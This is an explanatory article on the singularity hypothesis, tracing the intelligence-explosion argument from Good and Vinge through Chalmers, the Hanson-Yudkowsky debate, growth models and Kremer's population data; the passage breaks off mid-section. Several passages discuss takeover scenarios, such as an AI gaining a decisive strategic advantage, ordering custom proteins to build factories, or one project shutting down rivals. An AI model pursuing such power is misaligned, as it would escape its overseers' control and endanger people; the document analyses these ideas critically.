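# The technological singularity: whether accumulating knowledge leads to runaway machine intelligence

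## What the singularity hypothesis says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological growth becomes so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction or control. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a period is coming, and in its most common version machines cause it. People use what they know to find out more. A machine able to do research would do the same, and some of its research would go into building better machines, which would do better research in turn. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. Believers in the hypothesis expect the loop to produce superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

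### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" first appears in this context in *John von Neumann*, an obituary in which Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician. They discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. Later writers usually credit the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam did not say who made it, and he did not mention superhuman machines or any other new kind of mind in that sentence.

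The argument about machines arose separately. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of its timeline of such arguments. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he predicted an "explosion" once people could put a machine to work designing a better one. He published a fuller statement six years later, and nearly everyone who writes on the subject starts from it.

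In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

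Good's premises imply that a better machine would be built, but not how much better it would be or how long the next one would take, so they don't justify the word "unquestionably". If each redesign added half as much ability as the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first step. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which nobody did. His guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up much better.

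Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used Ulam's word "singularity" for the arrival of the kind of machine Good had described. In a January 1983 column in *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. His essay for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), made the idea famous. In it he named four ways superhuman intelligence might appear: computers might become intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely to machines, or biologists might improve the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

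He argues for runaway machine intelligence by analogy. Animals solve problems at about the speed of natural selection, because each solution has to be tried out in the world. Humans can simulate the trials in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals, and they would put some of their effort into building more intelligent successors on an even shorter timescale.

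Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running at enormous speed, from strong superhumanity, which is a difference in kind. He doubted that speed alone could produce strong superhumanity, since a dog's mind run fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. A fast copy of a good researcher would be enough to start the loop, but it is much less clear whether it would be enough for superintelligence in the full sense.

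Vinge described what would happen if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought that hardware to match a brain was ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute so much that machines were ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, he wrote, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. Hardware kept improving, and by Ray Kurzweil's count, a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. This rules out one way Vinge could have been wrong, but cheap hardware is still far from runaway machine intelligence.

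The most commonly cited dates for the singularity come from Kurzweil, an inventor and writer. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he stood by two old forecasts. He expects a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, conversing in text so well that nobody can tell it from a human, and the Singularity to come around 2045. By the Singularity he means people merging with AI and expanding their minds millions of times over, which is quite different from what Good had in mind.

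The 2045 date comes from hardware trends in Kurzweil's 2005 book. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts, 2015) reconstructs the arithmetic. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year, each year's new machines would perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, which was Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy that much, and a single year's production would exceed all human brains a billion times over. Kurzweil placed the Singularity at this billionfold mark. AI Impacts could not see why he chose that point rather than parity a decade earlier, and that objection seems reasonable. The 2045 date might serve as a latest plausible date, if software kept up.

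### Three meanings of one word

By 2007, people were using "singularity" for several claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who supports the explosion view, sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest and an ambitious version.

Kurzweil's school is accelerating change. Its members argue that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so people who expect the next fifty years to bring as much change as the last fifty will expect too little. In the ambitious version, progress also follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a claim of this type. Vinge's school is the event horizon. Its members argue that every advance so far has come from human brains, and that a world shaped by better minds would be stranger than most science fiction. In the ambitious version, nobody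 can predict anything about that world, because predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart. Good's school is the intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows rapidly because each generation of machines designs a better one. (Yudkowsky would also count humans who improve their own brains.) In the ambitious version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

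The modest versions of the hypothesis support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the ambitious ones conflict. Moore's law is the long trend towards more transistors on a chip. Anyone who extends it past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the claim that the future beyond that point is unpredictable. They also assume that superhuman minds wouldn't change the trend's pace, which contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's dates have a similar problem. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and self-improving AI during the 2030s, but he doesn't expect the Singularity until 2045, and a chain reaction at the speed of transistors would hardly take that long.

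The ambitious horizon claim seems the weakest of the three. A poor chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move but can predict with great confidence who will win. Likewise, people may be able to forecast speed or outcomes even when they cannot forecast details.

In 2010 Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* counted nine meanings of the term. They ranged from infinite progress in finite time, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible, to an inflection point, when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. One study put the inflection point for physics at 1925, which would mean that the singularity in physics has already passed. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* that people now often used the word for the intelligence explosion alone. That version has the clearest premises, so it is the easiest to examine.

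### A chain of five claims

To get from ordinary research to a world that machines dominate, five things have to be true.

1. Knowledge helps to produce more knowledge.
2. Machines can do the research that improves machines.
3. Returns do not fall too fast. Better machines must speed up research by enough to make up for the remaining problems being harder.
4. The process carries on until the result far exceeds human intelligence.
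5. That intelligence brings power over the world.

Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Old discoveries might stop helping with new ones, so that even tireless research would add knowledge only at a steady pace. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the development of more capable AI with or without human help, might always need people for some step, and their speed would then limit its pace. Machines might take over every step, but each gain might take more effort than the last one had saved. Self-improvement might work well for a while and then reach a physical limit, or stall at Vinge's weak superhumanity, with minds that were very fast but no deeper than good human ones. And a superintelligence might exist without ruling anything, because its owners confined it, rivals had one too, or the things it wanted done took years to build. Nick Bostrom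 calls the contrary case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world.

Someone who gave each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would give the whole hypothesis only a 33% chance. How much of the hypothesis survives depends on which claim fails. If knowledge does not build on itself, there is no feedback loop. If only the step from intelligence to power fails, the world would still contain minds far better than any human's.

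The claims also require different evidence. How much faster programmers work with AI is relevant to whether machines can do the research, but almost irrelevant to whether a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre a government.

### How fast the loop could run

Whether the loop fizzles, keeps pace or runs away is partly a question about the shape of a curve. For AI, two quantities matter most. Compute is the amount of computing power that goes into training, running or experimenting on AI systems. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how little compute a system needs to reach a given ability. When a better training method produces the same ability from half the compute, A has doubled. Suppose that A grows like this:

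dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the initial pace. The growth exponent p, written as r in some papers, measures how much existing efficiency helps with the next gain. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, efficiency initially grows by 10% a year for any value of p. The curves then diverge as follows.

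| Growth exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Growth never stops, but doublings take ever longer |
| p = 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential growth |
| p = 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite at year 10 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. At p = 2 that factor is one half, so the doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. These times add up to 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a decade. This is called hyperbolic growth, and its curve reaches infinity at a finite date. At p = 0.5 each doubling takes longer than the last, and after a century A has reached 36, compared with about 22,000 under exponential growth.

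Just above the threshold, the difference is hard to see early on. With p = 1.1 the curve also goes to infinity, in year 100, but its first doubling takes 6.7 years, compared with 6.9 for the exponential. An observer would have to detect that gap of less than three months to tell the two curves apart.

An intelligence explosion could happen without A ever becoming infinite. At p = 1 with k = 10 a year, A would double every 25 days, which is surely fast enough to count as the explosion Good described. Yudkowsky's chain reaction is also only exponential if every round takes the same time. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but he described each generation arriving sooner than the last, which sounds more like p above 1. His essay has no equations, and Sandberg observed that the outcome depends on which equations a reader supplies.

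Faster-than-exponential growth also does not always reach infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes this point about a class of curves that most discussion neglects, and Sandberg's earlier survey contains an example. Replacing A^p with A(1 + log A), in suitable units, gives the solution exp(e^t − 1), which outgrows every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm changes the solution to exp(tan t), which does blow up, at t = π/2.

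Some growth economists have ruled out p > 1 because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thought this too quick. Physicists' theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists take them as a sign of where the theory stops applying, while still using it everywhere else. The same reasoning applies to the equation for A. The p = 2 curve reaches infinity in year 10. One day earlier it is at only 3,650, but its next doubling is due in twelve hours, and some delay that the equation leaves out would have limited growth long before then.

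Several researchers found that the historical growth of world population fitted a hyperbola that would reach infinity at a finite date. Since about 1970, the population has grown more slowly than that curve.

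## The case for and against an intelligence explosion around 2013

From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, held a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. University researchers took up the subject more slowly. In April 2013 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays and commentary edited by Amnon Eden and three colleagues. That year the institute, which had just changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It collects a late-2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI could "foom", their word for improving itself very quickly.

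### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Summit and turned his talk into a paper the following year. He wanted to make anyone who rejected the singularity say which step of the argument was wrong. In his terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises.

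1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each line of the argument also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a ban, or a lack of interest. This exception is narrower than it seems, because if machines tried as hard as they could to design better machines and failed, that would show that a premise was false rather than count as a defeater.

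Chalmers had two arguments for premise 1. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings in a computer closely enough to get the same behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom showed that the second argument was weaker. Intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and we would still find that it had evolved on our planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have no one to observe them. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers relied mainly on the first argument and treated the second as secondary. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

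Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI, because only some methods are easy to extend. Copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy smarter than the original, but a learning algorithm can usually be improved or run for longer. Machine learning was one of Chalmers's examples of an extendible method, and developers use it to build today's leading systems, so this premise has held up well.

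The argument depends most on premise 3. If a machine is more intelligent than its designer by some amount, δ, it should be able to design a machine that its designer could not, one more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Each new machine should be able to do the same, until the increases add up to superintelligence. This works only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers named this the proportionality thesis and called it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

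How far intelligence rises depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Good's premises also allow shrinking gains. If the gains start at 10% and halve with each generation, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

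Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observed that modest differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This example shows that a somewhat cleverer person can design a much more useful object, but the thesis is about how clever the object is, and Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing. Chalmers also argued that speed and numbers might be enough even if intelligence stopped rising, since a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond any human institution.

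Chalmers also tried to do without the idea of general intelligence, which many psychologists dispute. His argument requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and something people care about, such as doing science. If the link is weak, programming skill could explode while most other abilities stayed the same. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused in his talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper's definitions only partly address this complaint. They rank machines against people and mice, but a thesis about proportionate increases requires a scale with units, and Chalmers conceded that his argument would work on some scales and fail on others.

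The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 responses to Chalmers. By his count, about four contributors thought a singularity likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea. To his "mild disappointment", none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out such a series because each machine has to beat its creator by at least δ. This is logically correct, but it doesn't explain why a step of that size should be available every time. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) rejected the argument because he found its assumptions about growth scientifically implausible.

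A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences objected that Good's argument would also predict a teaching explosion. A superteacher would be someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen, because pupils' brains limit what they can learn, and a teacher who is 10% better won't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better. Machine design may well be different, but showing this requires facts about machines, since Good's argument has the same form in both cases.

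Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) supplied some of those facts in *Intelligence Explosion*, their chapter for the Eden volume. A machine that only matched a human researcher would have advantages no human has. It could move onto more hardware, think through much longer chains of steps, copy itself, edit its own code, and work with copies that shared its goals. They also described a "computing overhang". If the software for human-level AI proved very hard to write while chips kept getting cheaper, then by the time someone wrote it there would be enough hardware to run a huge number of copies at once. These points make a strong case that machines would not stay at the human level for long, but a weaker case for a runaway, because the gain from filling existing hardware with copies comes only once.

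### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out to turn Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion into a quantitative question. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster processors or better algorithms, each of which lets it think better. He called the gain from doing this the return on cognitive reinvestment, and asked whether it is large enough to keep the process going.

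He explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from fission products that took a while to decay. If prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, had been enough on their own to bring k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

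So the pace depends on how soon each gain can be reinvested as well as on its size. Yudkowsky thought that an AI rewriting its own software would be like a reactor running on prompt neutrons, while one that had to wait for new chip factories would be like Fermi's pile. In one of his examples, an investment that multiplies itself by 100 in a year is much worse than one that multiplies itself by 1.001 every hour, which grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if every gain is reinvested.

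Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes. In a fizzle, k is below 1 because each equal gain in performance takes many times more computing power than the last. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one. In a combustion, k is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the whole economy gradually. In an explosion, prompt k is well above 1 and the first AI to reach that point far outpaces everyone else. Yudkowsky expected the explosion. He denied that the reactor was an argument for it, and he noted that Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict when his pile would start, while nobody understood thinking that well.

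Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate his marker for *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement in the brain had been much harder than the one before, the later step should have taken far longer. Brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. More efficient wiring could have let brains keep the same ability while using less energy. Brains kept growing instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky concluded that evolution had not met sharply diminishing returns, and that engineers, who can plan ahead, shouldn't meet them in that range either.

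He admitted that the fossil dates prove little unless we know how much minds improved in each interval, which he could only roughly gauge from brain sizes, tools and campfires. Selection may also have acted on brains more intensely as time went on, which would mean that more optimisation went into the later step than its length suggests. He thought this could not hide a steep fall in returns, because a mutation that gives only a tiny advantage usually dies out. The evidence counts against the fizzle, at least between apes and humans. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level, which evolution has never produced.

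Another difficulty is that humans needed both brainpower and accumulated knowledge to reach the Moon. Language and writing let each generation start with what the last one learned. If most of the human lead over chimpanzees came from gaining this ability, which can happen only once, a better brain would not bring a second lead of the same kind. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself and found it hard to settle from growth records. He answered that humans seemed unlikely to have gained every ability of this kind already. People cannot copy a skill from one brain to another or rewrite their own brains, but an AI might do both.

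Chess programs gave him evidence in both directions. Multiplying the computing power of an unchanged program adds only a roughly constant number of points to its rating, as a believer in the fizzle would expect. But the programs also improved. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power. With a 500-point rating lead, the stronger player should score about 95% of the available game points. The gain from software was probably larger than this comparison shows, since the figure for Deep Blue's computing power leaves out its special-purpose chess chips.

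Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms matter more than better hardware, and that AI won't arrive at a fixed level of computing power, because the amount needed changes as algorithms improve. That seems right, and it undermines Kurzweil's method of predicting the date of the singularity from hardware. However, human programmers made all of the improvements to chess software, so chess shows that the software had a lot of room to improve, but not that it could have improved itself.

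Yudkowsky also drew a simpler argument from Moore's law. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, processor speed follows the p = 2 curve and becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky had used this argument since he was a teenager, but by 2013 he no longer believed the figures. He expected an AI to improve its algorithms and take over existing machines long before new chips arrived. He kept only the general claim that chips should improve faster if the people who make them think faster, unless the work happens to get much harder at exactly that moment.

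The calculation also leaves out the growth in research effort. Yudkowsky noted in his own list of evidence that Intel, the chipmaker, put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips. A fixed team of programs, however fast, would not have achieved a doubling every 18 months of its own time. Yudkowsky answered that computing power had still grown faster than the cost of the research.

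He acknowledged that he had formalised little of this. His model gave "only vague qualitative predictions", and he ranked the ways of adding brainpower informally, with more minds helping least, bigger or faster minds helping more, and better-designed minds helping most. He guessed that an explosion would need an AI much cleverer than a program that optimises code but well short of a fast team of von Neumanns, though he said the guess came mostly from ignorance. He proposed writing down exact curves for the returns on each kind of investment and discarding those inconsistent with history.

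One part of his scenario has since been partly tested. He imagined the AI learning to predict the shapes of proteins, ordering custom proteins by email, and using them to build tiny factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised program, largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins, but this has not led to tiny factories. A general superintelligence might do more with the same knowledge, but the step from prediction to factories is clearly longer than the scenario suggested.

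### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson expected enormous change too. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps in the pace of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. If the next jump resembled these, he wrote in 2008, the world economy's doubling time would fall from about 15 years to between a week and a month. His preferred cause was the emulation, a working copy of a scanned human brain. Anyone with a computer could run one and so gain a skilled worker almost at once. But he denied that a single project could pull away from the rest of the world.

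Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had any of them. He then lost most of his funding, and the team broke up in the early 1970s.

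Hanson doubted that a few more brilliant ideas would have saved Engelbart's project. He thought that travelling forward in time and seeing a modern computer would have made little difference to Engelbart. Useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

He took the same view of minds, arguing that a mind is capable mostly because it knows many particular things, and that general principles of thinking add comparatively little. This is why he admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long effort to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. If he was right, an AI project could not get far ahead by finding one clever design. It would need millions of pieces of knowledge and skill, most of which other people would already have. It would get these sooner by buying or copying them than by working alone.

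Trade and copying would then keep the competitors close together. Hanson listed what widens the winner's lead in a race: a few crucial design choices, early wins that make later ones easier, and a prize that the first arrival can seize. Leaks, shared standards, and suppliers who profit from a customer's success all narrow it. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form, but the first farmers and the first industrial nations gained smaller leads over their neighbours, which he attributed mainly to information having become easier to copy. An AI firm with a useful improvement would also have a good reason to sell it, just as a novelist earns more from selling a book than from keeping the manuscript.

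Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because better tools did not improve the brains of the team inventing them. An AI that improved its own thinking would complete the loop. He also disputed the comparison with trading economies. China can catch up with richer countries because knowledge crosses borders, but chimpanzees never caught up with humans because none of the genes for better brains crossed over to them. If AI projects used designs too different to share, they would be in the chimpanzees' position. If returns were high enough near the end, a seven-day lead might let one project shut down all the others.

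One objection to an intelligence explosion is that the rest of the world, with its billions of brains, could still outthink one machine. Yudkowsky suspected that people combine their intelligence very badly. In 1999 Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people in a 62-move game of internet chess, in which the team voted on its moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion during the game, and admitted that this weakens the example a good deal. Copies of an AI, unlike people, could pass a skill directly from one to another.

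They also disagreed about method. Hanson distrusted theories that nobody had tested on familiar cases, and preferred to look at how similar events had gone before. Yudkowsky replied that people choose different events for comparison. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the rise of farming and industry, and someone online chose prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky also thought that Hanson's model of emulations left out the most important possibility, minds with a better design than the human one. Hanson answered that he could leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible.

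Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right to find the other's evidence thin. Four jumps in growth are too few to support Hanson's forecast of a doubling time between a week and a month, and Yudkowsky's estimates of returns rested on judgement. Later developments have mostly favoured Hanson's view that projects can share what they learn. Language models get much of their ability from a huge amount of human writing, and nearly all of them use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky had already moved "significantly" towards taking Hanson's picture seriously because chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their code. But the transformer is also a single design idea that improved almost everything, which is more like what Yudkowsky expected.

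### What experts thought at the time

Two surveys from those years asked AI researchers about the same questions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports polls sent in 2012 and 2013 to people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI and on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The table gives the median answers.

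| Respondents | Number who replied | Even chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of that | Within 30 years of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues | 352 of 1,634 | about 2061 | 10% | 50% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical human, while Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The earlier polls also drew many respondents from conferences on general AI, and these people were probably more inclined than most researchers to expect such AI. Still, all three groups gave superintelligence at least an even chance of arriving within a generation of human-level AI, and very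 few respondents expected it within two years.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about the explosion argument itself. They described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Half of those who answered thought the argument unlikely (24%) or quite unlikely (26%) to be broadly correct, 21% thought it about as likely as not, and 29% thought it likely (17%) or quite likely (12%). The researchers answered before large language models existed, and forecasts now put human-level AI much sooner than they did then.

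## How accumulated knowledge speeds up its own growth

Economists can check the first of the five claims, that knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, against at least a million years of human invention. The pace of invention rose for most of that time. The reason it rose matters a great deal for the singularity hypothesis, because that reason may no longer apply.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

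Using knowledge does not use it up. Only one farmer at a time can plough with an ox, but any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough. Economists call the ox a rival good and the idea a non-rival one. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990).

One of his examples is a company that spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a second factory and set of workers, it can make twice as many drives from the same design. If it also doubles the engineers' hours and gets a 30-megabyte drive, it has doubled its inputs and tripled the total storage it produces. A larger population gains in the same way, because it has more ideas and more people can use each one without developing it again.

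In Romer's equation, the rate at which researchers produce new designs is proportional to their total skill multiplied by the number of designs that already exist. An engineer today invents more than an equally educated engineer a century ago because she can build on everything people have invented since. With a fixed number of researchers, the equation makes the number of designs grow exponentially forever. Romer admitted that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If old designs helped a little less than proportionately, growth would slow down. He chose the proportional version because it kept the algebra simple and because he saw no sign that research opportunities were running out. Later measurements have made the second reason much harder to believe.

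### Population and technology

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started with two assumptions and used the fact that ideas are non-rival to explain why the world's population grew faster and faster.

The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas. If T is the level of technology, L is the population and g is a constant for how inventive people are, technology grows at this percentage rate:

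(dT/dt)/T = gL

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that population grows whenever people have more than they need to live on. Suppose that total output is T × L^α. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then T/L^(1−α). If the population always adjusts until output per person is back at subsistence, L^(1−α) must rise in step with T. With α at two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

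(dL/dt)/L = gL/(1−α)

Multiplying both sides by L gives dL/dt = gL²/(1−α). This is the growth equation with p = 2, so the population should follow a hyperbola. More people have more ideas, which they use to produce more food, and more food supports more people.

Kremer also considered a more conservative assumption, that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population's growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of its size, and the modeled population still reaches infinity in finite time. The feedback loop can therefore continue despite substantial diminishing returns, as long as better technology keeps increasing the number of inventors.

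He tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back a million years. The table gives some of them.

| Year | World population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% |

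Across 37 periods, annual population growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. If this relationship had continued after 1960, when there were 3.02 billion people, the population would have become infinite around 2023.

The 92% figure overstates the fit, because a few recent decades of fast growth influence it heavily. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer periods, the figure fell to 62%, although the slope barely changed. The oldest numbers are also rough guesses from archaeology. Kremer replied that even a large percentage error in a growth rate of 0.0003% is tiny in absolute terms, which seems right, since nobody doubts that Stone Age populations grew very slowly.

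One objection is that the most populous countries have often not been the most inventive. Romer thought that the number of trained people mattered, and that a large population was no substitute for trade with the rest of the world. Kremer answered that his model applies to everyone who can share ideas, not to single countries. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it could use technology from just as many inventors. He also allowed that poor people may have less chance to invent, but in his model income stays near subsistence for most of history, so this would not change the long-run pattern.

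### Five landmasses cut off by the sea

The population record can't rule out that technology speeds up by itself and population grows as a result. To separate the two explanations, Kremer needed societies of different sizes that could not copy from one another. Around 10,000 BC, the ice caps melted and the rising sea covered the land bridges between several parts of the world. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans restored contact around 1500.

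| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. Tasmanians had also lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that stayed inhabited, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

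Those odds assume that size affects technology only through population. But a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking. Kremer's numbers fit less well than his ranking. When he set the constant in his model to match the Old World, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the real density. The constant was also about six times as large as the one he had estimated from world population. He suspected that poor data and differences in land quality caused the mismatches, and was surprised that so crude a model came as close as it did.

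### Why the curve broke

The best-known forecast from a population hyperbola is older than Kremer's model. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They had no economic theory, only the idea that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so that a larger population might grow faster. Their formula was:

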